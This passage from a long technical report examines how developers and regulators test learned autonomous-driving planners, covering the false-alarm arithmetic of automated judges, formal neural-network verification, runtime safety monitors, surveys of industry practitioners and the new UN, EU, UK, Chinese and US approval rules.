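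Agreement on a benchmark is not evidence about deployed fleets either. The reviewers checked whether a program applied its criteria correctly to four-second paths that public research models produced for recorded scenes. Other road users did not react, and nobody drove the paths. A robotaxi company's software and streets are different, and its judge has to assess long runs with rare events that the benchmark may not contain. The company would have to repeat the comparison on its own runs. High benchmark scores are even weaker evidence about a fleet, since the rank correlation across the 23 models between PlanContext's main route score and the NAVSIM score on the same scenes was −0.542.

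### One million runs

When unsafe runs are rare, even an accurate judge can flag more acceptable runs than unsafe ones. Suppose a developer simulates a million runs, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and the judge detects 95 percent of the unsafe runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the acceptable ones. It would flag 950 unsafe runs and 9,990 acceptable ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
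| **1,000 unsafe runs** | 950 | 50 |
| **999,000 acceptable runs** | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The judge classifies 99 percent of runs correctly, but a program that passed every run would be correct for 99.9 percent. Fewer than 9 percent of the 10,940 flagged runs are unsafe. If a person needs two minutes per run, reviewing them takes about 365 hours, or nine working weeks. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce this work but increase the number of missed unsafe runs.

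False alarms also make it hard to compare two versions of a planner. Suppose an update halves the number of unsafe runs to 500. The judge then flags 475 of those and 9,995 acceptable runs, a total of 10,470, which is only 4 percent fewer than before. If the new version drives in a slightly unfamiliar style that raises the false-alarm rate from 1 to 1.05 percent, the total does not fall at all. Developers therefore need people to review at least a sample of the flagged runs from each version.

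The 50 missed runs are the more serious problem, because nobody looks at them. They are among the 989,060 passed runs, about one in every 20,000. Reviewers would have to watch about 59,000 randomly chosen passes for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A second automated judge helps if it makes different mistakes. If it independently detects 95 percent of unsafe runs, only two or three of the 50 remain undetected. But two judges trained on the same labels, or built on the same model, may miss mostly the same runs.

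As with human reviewers, engineers can measure the judge's detection rate with less work by mixing in runs known to be unsafe. If the judge flags all of 59 randomly chosen examples, they can claim with 95 percent confidence that it detects at least 95 percent of unsafe runs like these. The claim doesn't cover kinds of unsafe driving that no expert has yet recognised, because the examples can't include them.

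## Formal proof and checks while driving

A simulated run tests one set of values, so even a million successful runs leave some values untested. A formal proof covers every value in a stated range. Engineers can try to prove a property of the trained network before release, or they can skip the proof and have a second program check each of the network's decisions as the car drives.

### What a proof would state

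A proof about a planner needs an input region, a property and assumptions about the world outside the network. For the left turn, the region could be every situation in which an oncoming car is 20 to 30 metres away and travelling at 10 to 18 m/s. Such a car arrives within three seconds and the turn takes slightly longer, so the property is that the planner waits. If $f$ is the network, $X$ the region and $Y$ the set of acceptable outputs, the claim is

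$$\text{for every } x\in X:\quad f(x)\in Y$$

The proof covers infinitely many combinations of distance and speed, but it doesn't rule out a collision. The waiting car is safe only if the oncoming driver stays in lane and the measured distance is right, so engineers have to state both as assumptions. They also need a second property, for example that the planner turns when the road is clear for 150 metres, because otherwise a planner that never turns would pass.

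Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, argue that every specification will have gaps, because the real world allows too many combinations and keeps changing. A proof can't reveal a property that nobody thought to include in the specification.

### A network with two neurons

Many networks are built from a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and the output

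$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$$

Suppose $y$ is a steering command that must never exceed 0.6. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the range of possible values through the network. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so $y$ lies between $0-0.5=-0.5$ and $1-0=1$. The upper bound is above 0.6, so the property remains unproved.

The network never actually exceeds 0.5. Interval bounds miss this because they combine the largest first term, which requires $x=1$, with the smallest second term, which requires $x$ to be at most 0.5. A better method splits the range at 0.5 and keeps the expressions instead of replacing them with numbers:

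| Part of the range | First term | Second term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0\le x\le 0.5$ | $x$ | $0$ | $x$, at most 0.5 |
| $0.5\le x\le 1$ | $x$ | $x-0.5$ | $x-(x-0.5)=0.5$ |

This proves that $y$ is at most 0.5. Splitting alone would not have been enough, because interval bounds on the upper half still give a maximum of 1.

The split was useful because the second neuron was undecided, meaning its input could be negative or positive. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so ten can produce up to 1,024 cases and thirty can produce more than a billion.

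Verification programs avoid most of these cases with branch and bound. They calculate bounds for the whole region and split it only where the result is inconclusive. They also look for tighter bounds. In the example, $\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ is at least $x-0.5$, so $y\le x-(x-0.5)=0.5$ over the whole range, without splitting. Zero is also a valid lower bound for $\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$, but it gives only $y\le1$. In a large network, a program has to choose such a bound for every undecided neuron, and even the best choices usually leave some regions to split.

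### The largest driving networks

An annual competition is a good measure of what verification programs can handle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved that the network had the required property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

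The competition's driving networks mostly concern perception. Three of them classify traffic signs and have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. The property to prove is that a sign keeps its class when the pixels change slightly. Another set, with up to 68 million parameters, generates images of a vehicle ahead and then estimates its distance, which has to stay close to the distance requested. The programs didn't necessarily solve every problem about these networks. A smaller track had 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, which is closer to a driving decision.

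The competition's best-known decision networks come from aviation and recommend which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and only 300 neurons. When researchers first checked their properties, some proofs took days and others never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each proof.

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) puts the practical limit of verification at a few hundred neurons, while planners that generate paths often have millions. The competition's much larger networks don't contradict this, because difficulty depends on the input region as well as the network's size. The 68-million-parameter network has only five inputs, each confined to a small range. In closed-loop driving, the bounds for one moment become the input region for the next, so any looseness in them grows.

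Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, verified a property of steering networks. They trained four end-to-end networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 neurons, to steer a simulated car travelling at a constant 20 mph, using camera images. Two drove on a highway and two on a city road with tighter bends. On each road, one network learned only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun.

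The simulator supplied a clear image and a foggy one from the same camera position, and the researchers considered every blend of the two:

$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{fog}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le1$$

This turns thousands of varying pixels into one unknown number. A verification program calculated how far any blend could move the steering from its clear-weather value. A network passed if the average shift along the road could not exceed about 0.84 degrees, an error that would take the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds. Each calculation took a few minutes.

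The proofs agreed with simulated drives in all six highway cases that compared another condition with clear weather, and in four of six on the city road. In the other two, the largest network stayed in its lane in fog and at night but failed the proof, which allowed the strength of the disturbance to change arbitrarily from one position to the next. The same network passed the proof for low sun but used up its entire margin of 0.67 metres in the corresponding drive, so passing a proof of this kind doesn't mean that any margin is left.

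The agreement on the highway is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had used the same drives to choose the 1.85 seconds. Averaging over the road also lets a long error to the left cancel a later one to the right. On the city road, the network trained only in clear conditions steered the car out of its lane in full fog, although the calculated shift was 69 percent of the limit. Ghalan and colleagues point to a blend with 41 percent fog, where the shift reached 101 percent of the limit, but exceeding the limit there doesn't explain why the car left its lane in full fog.

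Verification programs can themselves be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list competition results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, including 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. The organisers can usually detect such errors only if they know the answer in advance or another program finds a counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. A long-term goal of the competition is to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that engineers needn't trust the code that produced them.

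None of these results shows that a learned planner will avoid collisions in traffic. A proof would have to cover many steps and include other drivers, whose moves depend partly on the planner's. To avoid having to verify a large planner, Nath and colleagues verify a small controller that follows paths sampled from it. They then build a library of verified paths for the robot to use. They tested this method on small robots and simulated quadcopters rather than cars.

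### Checking each path in the car

A runtime monitor is a separate program in the vehicle that checks the planner's output and can replace it with a safe action. It needs a proof only for the current situation, which makes the task much smaller. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated this approach with test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Its best-known form comes from a 2020 study by Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the procedure:

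1. The planner proposes a path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The monitor calculates all the positions that each road user could legally reach, a method known as reachability analysis.
3. It finds the last moment on the proposed path at which the car could still avoid all of those positions.
4. From that moment, it plans a fallback path that ends in a lasting safe state, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
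5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the proposed path until that moment. If it fails, the car keeps to the fallback path from the previous check, which is still valid.

Suppose another car is 30 metres ahead at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s². After $t$ seconds, and until it stops, its distance from the automated car's current position lies between

$$30+10t-\tfrac12\cdot5t^2\quad\text{and}\quad 30+10t+\tfrac12\cdot5t^2$$

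After one second the range is 37.5 to 42.5 metres. After two seconds it is 40 to 60 metres, and a driver who braked fully has just stopped at the 40-metre point.

The automated car is travelling at 14 m/s, and its fallback is to brake at 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. It needs $14\times0.3+14^2/8=28.7$ metres to stop. That leaves 11.3 of the available 40 metres before it has to begin the fallback, or about 0.8 seconds at its current speed. The monitor repeats the calculation many times in that period. If the other driver doesn't brake, the deadline moves later with each check, and the car carries on normally as long as its planner slows it before the gap gets too small.

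The monitor doesn't depend on how the planner works, so developers can retrain the planner without proving the monitor correct again. This is a big advantage over road testing, because miles driven before an update are much weaker evidence afterwards. However, a worse planner will trigger the fallback more often.

Pek and Althoff guarantee only that the car won't cause an accident while others obey traffic law. Koschi and Althoff argue that a guarantee under this assumption is better than none, and without some limit on other drivers' behaviour few paths would pass. The monitor can widen its prediction when it detects a driver breaking a rule. In the Cruise crash, however, a monitor might have detected too late that the oncoming driver was going straight on from a turning lane.

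### What the tests found

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) describes 127 tests with a BMW on a fenced site in August 2018, at up to 15 m/s. Foam dummies served as stationary obstacles, while moving cars and pedestrians were simulated in software. In some tests, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds, swerved from side to side and ignored a dummy car in its lane. The monitor made the car brake or swerve in time, and the car remained safe in all 127 tests. The results are convincing evidence that the car could follow the fallback paths, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if the 127 situations had been chosen at random, the results would rule out only failure rates above about 2.4 percent.

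To find out how often the monitor would intervene in normal traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich. They ran the monitor on the recordings afterwards and published the drive with the most interventions. Of 6,157 checks, 101 failed, or 1.64 percent. They examined each one and judged about half to be justified. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

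| Cause of the failed check | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | – |
| Uncertain data about the surroundings | 18 | – |
| Pedestrian suddenly on the road | 3 | – |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | – | 33 |
| Errors in the program that plans the fallback | – | 14 |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | – | 7 |

The drives averaged 23 minutes, so 54 unjustified failures in one drive is a lot, though several could belong to the same event. The longest unjustified fallback lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30 percent. Pek and Althoff write that passengers wouldn't immediately notice, but a driver close behind might. Because a person was driving, the results don't show how often the monitor would overrule a learned planner.

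The 2020 study used a simulation based on recorded drives in Munich. *The accident preventers* (Technical University of Munich, 2020) reports that the monitor looked three to six seconds ahead, and Althoff said it prevented accidents without making the driving worse. The university developed the method and BMW helped fund the research, so an independent test would be valuable.

Later researchers have varied the design. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour, such as following a lane, must supply both a planned path and a fallback. A checking program compares the fallback with the worst-case positions of other road users, and checks that the planned path obeys traffic rules and the car's physical limits. *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* puts a "safety shield" between a learned agent and the vehicle's controls. The shield checks the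 agent's proposed actions against rules such as keeping a safe distance, and changes or blocks any action that breaks a rule.

### What developers say they use

Waymo says its cars have an onboard validation layer that checks the paths its learned model generates. Mobileye says it builds its RSS formulas for safe distances into its driving software. Nvidia describes a system for production cars in which a learned end-to-end model drives while a conventional rule-based system runs in parallel as a safeguard.

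The companies' own descriptions make it plausible that checks in the car are common in commercial systems, but they don't establish how well the checks work. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how often each check rejects a path, how many of the rejections are justified, and how many dangerous paths it accepts. A check also doesn't have to involve formal proof. For example, a program that rejects any path passing within half a metre of a detected object is a runtime monitor, but it doesn't prove anything about where that object could move next.

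Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, and for lacking a formal specification against which a monitor could verify a path. The first objection partly applies to their own method, which assumes lawful behaviour. The second is more serious for anyone who wants a proof, because a safe distance alone doesn't show that the car has a complete fallback path.

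Developers who run a rule-based system beside a learned one must decide which takes priority when the two choose different actions. If the rule-based system always does, the car can't benefit from the learned planner in situations the rules don't cover, such as when a police officer waves it through a red light. But a learned planner that can overrule the rules may do so when it is wrong. Developers can let the rules override the planner only in a few serious dangers, such as an imminent collision, but the rules then no longer protect against lesser mistakes.

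### Wrong perception, caution and dangerous stops

A monitor that uses the same perception data as the planner is affected by any errors in it. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the monitor doesn't calculate that person's possible positions and may approve a path through them. A second perception system with different sensors can help, as long as it doesn't fail in the same conditions.

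Measurement errors weaken the guarantee too. Pek's test car estimated a standard deviation for each measured position and speed, and the monitor used it as the limit of the error. If the errors are normally distributed and the limit is one standard deviation either way, the error exceeds it about 32 percent of the time. A limit of three standard deviations would reduce this to about 0.3 percent but would make the monitor reject more paths.

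A monitor also becomes too cautious if it has to allow for everything other road users might do. In the example, the range of possible positions for one car grew from 5 to 20 metres within a second. Koschi and Althoff's predictions include "phantom vehicles" that might be hidden from view, which adds to the problem. At a left turn behind a parked lorry, a phantom car could always be about to appear, so a strict monitor may never allow the turn. Engineers can let the car creep forward for a better view or assume that hidden drivers keep to the speed limit, but that assumption fails if one is speeding.

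Adding rules can reduce false alarms. A third of the failed checks in the Munich drive resulted from missing right-of-way rules. With those rules, the monitor would no longer account for an oncoming driver turning across the car's path when the car has priority. But some drivers turn anyway, and the monitor would then approve paths that leave the car no way to avoid them.

A fallback can be dangerous even when the monitor works as designed. Suppose the fallback makes a car brake hard from 20 m/s while another car follows 20 metres, or one second, behind. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, their car travels 30 metres before it starts braking, and the two cars collide if they brake equally hard. The driver behind may be legally at fault for following too closely, but people in both cars can be hurt.

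Stopping is also a poor fallback in the middle of a junction, where the car may block another driver's path, as a Cruise car did in 2022. On a motorway, stopping in a live lane exposes passengers to fast traffic, and moving to the hard shoulder requires a clear path and reliable sensors. If a sensor fault triggered the fallback, the car may have to stop without knowing whether the shoulder is free.

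A driverless car that has stopped safely can become a hazard later, so a standstill can't always count as a lasting safe state. In July 2026, NHTSA complained that driverless cars were blocking ambulances and firefighters. Engineers have to test fallbacks as carefully as they test the planner, including what a stopped car does when a fire engine needs to get past.

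## Why automated methods seldom decide a release

Developers of deployed systems report that programs select, run and evaluate many of their tests, but that people decide whether the results justify a release. Accounts of release decisions can therefore give the impression that these companies use few automated methods.

| Step | What programs do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | Torc Robotics: search for perception errors that make a truck crash. Waymo: filter driving logs for rare events | Torc: choose the scenarios and the size of the errors. Waymo: review what the filter finds |
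| Running them | Waymo: simulate billions of miles | Safety drivers supervise early road tests |
| Judging the behaviour | Waymo: evaluate driving with a learned critic, and compare the car with a model of an attentive driver | Waymo: rate the worst harm a problem could have caused |
| Deciding that the evidence suffices | Waymo: estimate crash rates. BMW: estimate risk with Bayesian statistics | BMW: add qualitative analysis. Waymo: a committee makes a recommendation and a safety board decides |

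Torc's search comes from a research paper, and Waymo ran its log filter to build a public dataset, so neither example shows what happens before a typical release. Running tests is still often automated, because no fleet could drive billions of miles again after each update. Programs also do part of the work of choosing and judging tests, though published accounts don't show how much, and only the final decision clearly rests with people.

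### Finding a fault and approving a release

Engineers can use an automated method every day without giving it much influence over a release. Suppose an automated search finds a left turn in which the planner pulls out in front of a speeding car. Engineers replay the run, confirm that waiting would have prevented the crash, and repair the planner. They don't need to know how thorough the search was, because one credible failure justifies a repair.

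A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the planner may be safe or the program may have searched in the wrong place. Engineers could measure how thorough the program is by planting known faults in copies of the planner. If it finds 12 of 20, it misses about 40 percent of such faults. If the engineers had put the chance of a similar fault in the real planner at 50 percent, a confirmed failure would raise that to 100 percent, but a search that found nothing would lower it only to 29 percent.

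An automated result can stop a release more easily than it can justify one. At Waymo, reviewers must decide on every known problem relevant to a release, so a single automated finding can hold up the process. A good result has less influence because the safety board considers it together with the results for eleven other criteria.

Developers can also have a program reject a release automatically, for example if the new version fails any scenario that the old version passed. People choose the scenarios, but nobody has to judge each result. People still have to approve a version that passes, since it may have faults that the scenarios don't cover.

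### Twelve questions from one carmaker

*From Research to Practice*, the May 2026 review that reported the use of subset simulation in industry, describes in detail what engineers at one carmaker think of automated methods. The researchers don't name the company, but it is probably Volvo Cars, where two of the four work. The other two work at University College London.

The review began with a workshop in which four practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing automated driving systems. Five practitioners, only one of whom had helped write the questions, then rated them from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

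| Question | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| How does the choice between an end-to-end and a modular system affect verification and validation? | 4.4 |
| How can developers argue that testing of a system with end-to-end learning is complete? | 4.4 |
| How can they validate a simulation and manage its differences from reality? | 4.2 |
| How should they adapt conventional methods, such as unit tests, to end-to-end systems? | 4.0 |
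| How can they reuse safety evidence after retraining and software updates? | 3.8 |
| How can they test the quality of the data? | 3.6 |
| How can they argue that testing of automated driving systems in general is complete? | 3.4 |
| How can they define scenario-based testing systematically? | 3.4 |
| How can they deal with an infinite number of possible scenarios? | 3.2 |
| Which measures of coverage can they use? | 3.2 |
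| How can they cover the operational design domain and its rare scenarios well enough? | 2.8 |
| Which numerical measures define "enough testing" in closed-loop traffic? | 2.8 |

With five raters, the gap between 4.4 and 4.2 is one point from one person, so the exact order means little. The larger differences mean more. The raters scored the importance of completeness a full point higher for end-to-end systems than in general, which fits the difficulty of testing one large network whose parts engineers can't check separately.

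The researchers searched four databases for work on the top two questions and screened 1,389 papers. They kept 16 for the first question and one for the second. All 16 describe ways to generate critical scenarios: eight use search or constraints, four use reinforcement learning, two use generative models, and two add misleading patterns to images or clothing. Additional critical scenarios are useful, but a carmaker can learn little from them about how to change a validation strategy built for separate modules.

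The researchers found only one paper on completeness, but others may have studied the subject. The search excluded work that did not explicitly deal with end-to-end systems, which would rule out general research on coverage. It also aimed to find the most relevant papers rather than all of them.

### What the engineers liked, and what held them back

The researchers then presented the 17 papers to 21 practitioners, including the eight from the earlier workshops. The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant, and their comments show they valued automated tests that answer a specific engineering question.

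They rated one method, CCTest, highly valuable because it calculates the hardest situations a car should still be able to handle. In the cut-in from the simulation example, the automated car closes at 10 metres per second and needs a gap of at least 13.3 metres. With a gap of 10 metres, every planner with the same brakes will crash if it can only brake, and with 40 metres almost any planner will cope. A gap of 14 metres is a much better test, because a planner that brakes a tenth of a second later needs 14.3 metres and fails.

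The practitioners also thought that CoCoMagic, which compares two versions of a driving system, could help them check updates. It changes a scenario in a way that should affect the driving predictably, and searches for cases where the two versions differ most in how badly they break that expectation. Engineers can use this comparison to find what an update has made worse, even without an absolute standard for good driving.

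One attack prints a misleading pattern on a simulated pedestrian's shirt. The practitioners called it highly relevant because they knew of real cases in which the colour of clothing made perception software miss people partly or entirely. They were more sceptical of a method that changes individual pixels throughout a video, since a real camera might never record such changes. They also found the results of two reinforcement-learning methods hard to interpret or of uncertain use, partly because the traffic might be unrealistic.

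Realism was the most common concern. It gets harder to achieve as scenarios get more detailed, because the parameters depend on each other. Drivers slow down in fog, for instance, so a program that chooses speed and visibility independently will generate too many fast cars in thick fog. A scenario with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be related, and one with 50 has 1,225. The practitioners said that even simple cases need many parameters, and the papers often didn't make clear which ones the researchers included.

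The company's tools were another obstacle. Many of its scenarios are recordings that engineers can't fully search or modify, and its infrastructure doesn't yet support arbitrary simulation on a large scale. A search program can't reduce the gap in a cut-in from 15 to 14 metres if the simulator can only replay the original recording. The practitioners thought AutoFuzz, which evolves scenarios to find traffic violations, was promising, but said that adopting it would depend on better tools.

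Complex methods are also hard to integrate. SafeMVDrive uses a vision-language model to pick the most dangerous vehicle, a generative model to plan that vehicle's path, and another to turn the result into video from several cameras. If each of the three produced a realistic result 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 73 percent of the finished scenarios would be realistic. The practitioners thought the method was promising but expected it to take significant engineering effort. They also wanted a common framework for comparing methods, to decide which were worth that effort.

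SAFR-AV, the paper on completeness, starts from driving skills such as changing lanes. It finds recorded examples of each skill, learns how their parameters vary together, and generates plausible variations. The practitioners found this close to their own coverage-driven testing. But according to the review, it remains unclear what coverage target to set, how much coverage is achievable, how to measure it meaningfully, and how it relates to safety. The relation to safety matters most for a release, because a coverage figure doesn't give a crash rate.

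The 21 practitioners were reacting to presentations at a workshop, so their views don't show how the methods would have performed on the company's software. The review also summarises the discussion without counting how many of them held each view. The review is good evidence of the obstacles at one large carmaker, but robotaxi companies with their own simulators may face different ones.

### Earlier interviews and a survey

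Automated search seems to have been less common a few years earlier. *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023) reports on ten interviews with 13 people from seven companies in Sweden, held between May and November 2022. Four of the companies made vehicles and three provided IT services. The interviews covered driver assistance as well as automated driving.

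Everyone Song and colleagues interviewed mentioned simulation tools, but they found that scenario selection was "still dominantly manual". Very few interviewees described using search programs to find critical scenarios, although all were positive about the idea. Two engineers in one interview said they used such programs to explore a system's weaknesses, and two in another described creating difficult images, such as ones with partly hidden objects, to test perception.

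The engineers' reasons for caution resemble those in the 2026 review. A search could return many unsafe scenarios without showing what to learn from them or how likely they were in traffic. One engineer pointed out that without good sensor simulation, the search would find weaknesses only in the software that comes after perception. Another said that finding critical scenarios takes a lot of expert work with any method, because someone has to define what is critical and judge whether the results are realistic.

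Two engineers said their company tested few critical scenarios early in development because the software could still fail in simple ones. It concentrated on critical scenarios only once the system was stable and could handle most common situations. Search programs may therefore have been little used in 2022 partly because some of the systems were still immature.

The studies can't show how quickly adoption grew between 2022 and 2026, because they involved different people and questions, and the later one covered a single company. They also aren't fully independent, since Qunying Song, of Lund University and later University College London, led both. If the unnamed carmaker is Volvo Cars, a Swedish company, it may also have taken part in the earlier interviews.

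*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a still older survey, conducted between April and June 2019 and now mainly of historical interest. Forty percent of the respondents worked in the space industry and 9 percent in the automotive industry. Only 12 percent of the autonomous components they described used machine learning, so the survey provides little evidence about learned planners.

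Thirty-four respondents reported how they had verified and validated their autonomous components, and they could select several methods. Simulation accounts for 20 percent, unit and integration tests for 19 percent, manual reviews for 18 percent and automated model analysis for 3 percent. These are probably percentages of all selections, not of respondents, because no whole number of people out of 34 gives 19 or 20 percent (six is 18 percent and seven is 21 percent). The survey therefore shows that respondents selected automated analysis far less often than simulation or manual reviews, but not that only 3 percent of developers used it.

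### What the UN rules ask for

The new UN rules do not set a score that every planner has to reach, although regulators could give automated tests more influence by setting one. The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, in separate votes under agreements from 1958 and 1998. GlobalAutoRegs records the version under the 1958 agreement as Regulation No. 185.

The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes François Guichard, the secretary of the responsible working party, as expecting the rules to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a period of roughly one month before entry into force. January seems more reliable because it comes from a named official. As of October 2026, Regulation No. 185 had therefore been adopted but was probably not yet in force.

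Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the main requirements as they stood in the draft:

| Part | What the manufacturer has to provide |
|---|---|
| Safety management | Processes for development, production, deployment and later monitoring, which are subject to an audit |
| Testing | Evidence that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible |
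| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the system meets the requirements and poses no unreasonable risk |
| Monitoring in service | Reports of critical and significant occurrences on the road |

The adopted rules also require cars to record safety-relevant data, so that authorities can investigate what happened.

A manufacturer might claim that its planner leaves an adequate gap in the unprotected left turn, and support the claim with an automated search, an estimated crash rate and matched runs on a track. An assessor would then have to judge whether the search included speeding drivers and whether the simulation was accurate enough for the claim. The new ISO standard for qualifying virtual tests can help with the second question.

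The rules therefore allow automated evidence without letting a single result decide. The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules rely on a safety case rather than one clear performance threshold. This lets manufacturers use new methods, such as a better way of estimating crash rates, without waiting for the law to change. It also makes the quality of an approval depend on the people who assess the safety case.

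Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply the regulation can accept each other's approvals without further checks, so a weak assessment in one country could put a poorly tested planner on roads in several others. Session notes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive an approved car. The British representative answered that they applied only to the authority that grants the approval.

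The 1998 agreement has no such mutual recognition. Its members include the United States, Canada and China, which can build the rules into their own systems.

### Approval in Europe, China and the United States

The EU adopted a type-approval regulation for automated vehicles in 2022. According to Song and colleagues, it requires these vehicles to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in the conditions where they are meant to drive. These include scenarios that engineers derive or extrapolate, as well as those found in recorded data. Manufacturers would find it hard to cover so many scenarios by hand, so this requirement encourages automated test generation. The regulation also requires an assessment of whether simulations are credible.

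The safety principles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle also needs an "authorised self-driving entity", an organisation responsible for how it drives. The government said in 2025 that it planned to implement the full system in the second half of 2027. "Careful and competent" is a sensible standard, but a program can't apply it to a left turn until someone defines it in terms of measurable behaviour.

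王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reports that a mandatory Chinese national standard was complete and going through approval in June. It builds on the same combination of test methods as the UN rules but adds standardised scenarios and clearer minimum requirements for each level of automation. Standardised scenarios make it easier to compare cars and automate the verdict, but they bring back the risk that developers optimise a planner for the known tests.

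In the United States, states control much of the access to public roads. California requires several permits, and the law firm Hunton describes its requirements as more burdensome than some other states'. Under California's 2018 deployment rules, a manufacturer had to certify that it had tested its cars and was satisfied that they were safe for public roads. Even if a program produced all the test results, the company still had to make that declaration.

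No federal standard yet sets a minimum performance for automated driving. Hunton summarises several steps NHTSA took towards more specific oversight on 30 and 31 July 2026. One was to announce ASCEND, a $5 million consortium in which experts and companies will gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles. The three-year project could run until about mid-2029.

NHTSA also gave Zoox the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi from parts of eight vehicle safety standards. These cover equipment such as windscreen wipers, lamps, brakes and rear visibility, so whether the car meets them has almost no bearing on when it decides to turn. A more relevant condition of the exemption allows NHTSA to issue operational authorisations and expand them as the technology matures. Officials can therefore widen a service in stages as they gain confidence in the car.

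NHTSA is also updating its technical guidance for the first time since 2017. The new guidance will cover emergency responders, safety management, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. Robotaxis have had several known failures in these areas. NHTSA (2026) earlier asked for comments on the draft UN rules and how they might relate to future American measures.

Supporters of the new rules don't treat approval as final proof of safety either. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation's advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, says the true test will come from operational experience. This is realistic, but that experience will include any injuries caused by faults that earlier tests missed.

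### How well the explanations hold up

There is strong direct evidence that an agreed specification is lacking. Interviewees in the nine-company study reported no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria, and the 2026 review left the relation between coverage and safety unresolved. A runtime monitor can reject a path in a fraction of a second because its developers have defined what makes a path unsafe, but no company has published an equivalent definition for a whole release.

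This explanation has limits, because a company can set its own criteria. Waymo chooses targets before each evaluation, and a program could easily compare the results with them. The decision is harder to automate when some results improve and others get worse. Suppose a new version should cause slightly fewer injuries but will block traffic more often, occasionally including an ambulance. A program can choose between the versions only if people have already decided how many blocked roads one avoided injury is worth. Waymo's safety board can make that judgement for a particular release without agreeing on a number that applies to every release.

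There is also direct evidence that practitioners doubt the tests themselves. The carmaker's engineers gave simulation credibility a rating of 4.2, and practitioners in both studies questioned whether generated scenarios were realistic. There is less evidence that they distrust automated judges. None of the carmaker's 12 questions is about how to decide whether a planner behaved acceptably in a run. Researchers have found errors in scoring formulas and learned critics, so companies have good reason not to let these judges approve a release alone. It is still an inference that companies keep the decision with people for this reason.

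Practitioners named the cost of tools and integration, which is a convincing reason for a carmaker not to use a research method. But cost doesn't explain who makes the final decision, because Waymo already has extensive tools for automated testing and people still decide on its releases. Better tools would probably lead other companies to run more automated tests without changing who approves the software.

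Liability is a popular explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it. In the Swedish interviews, one specialist said that a company's responsibilities affect what it tests. A supplier of driving software may concentrate on scenarios that cause problems, while a vehicle manufacturer must ensure that the whole car remains safe in all relevant scenarios. This concerns the scope of testing rather than whether a person or a program decides a release.

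Liability might favour either a human decision or a fixed automated criterion. Companies may want a person to decide because a court may ask somebody to explain the decision after a crash. A fixed criterion could also help in court, by showing that managers did not lower the standard to meet a deadline. Finding out which effect is stronger would require evidence from company lawyers or records of actual decisions.

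The rules explain why a company has to answer for its decision to release, but only partly why its staff weigh the evidence themselves. Regulation No. 185 requires a manufacturer to defend a safety case, the British Act requires a responsible organisation, and California has asked manufacturers to declare that they were satisfied. None of these requirements prevents a company from basing its decision entirely on a calculated result. The new UN rules also can't be the reason for Waymo's procedure, which the company published more than a year before the vote on them.

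Company secrecy limits what outsiders know about the use of automated methods. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues write that proprietary constraints contribute to the lack of information about development practice. Song and colleagues asked interviewees for general views rather than details of their work, to avoid conflicts with company confidentiality. This was probably necessary to get the interviews, but it made interviewees less likely to mention an internal search program or an automatic criterion for rejecting a release.

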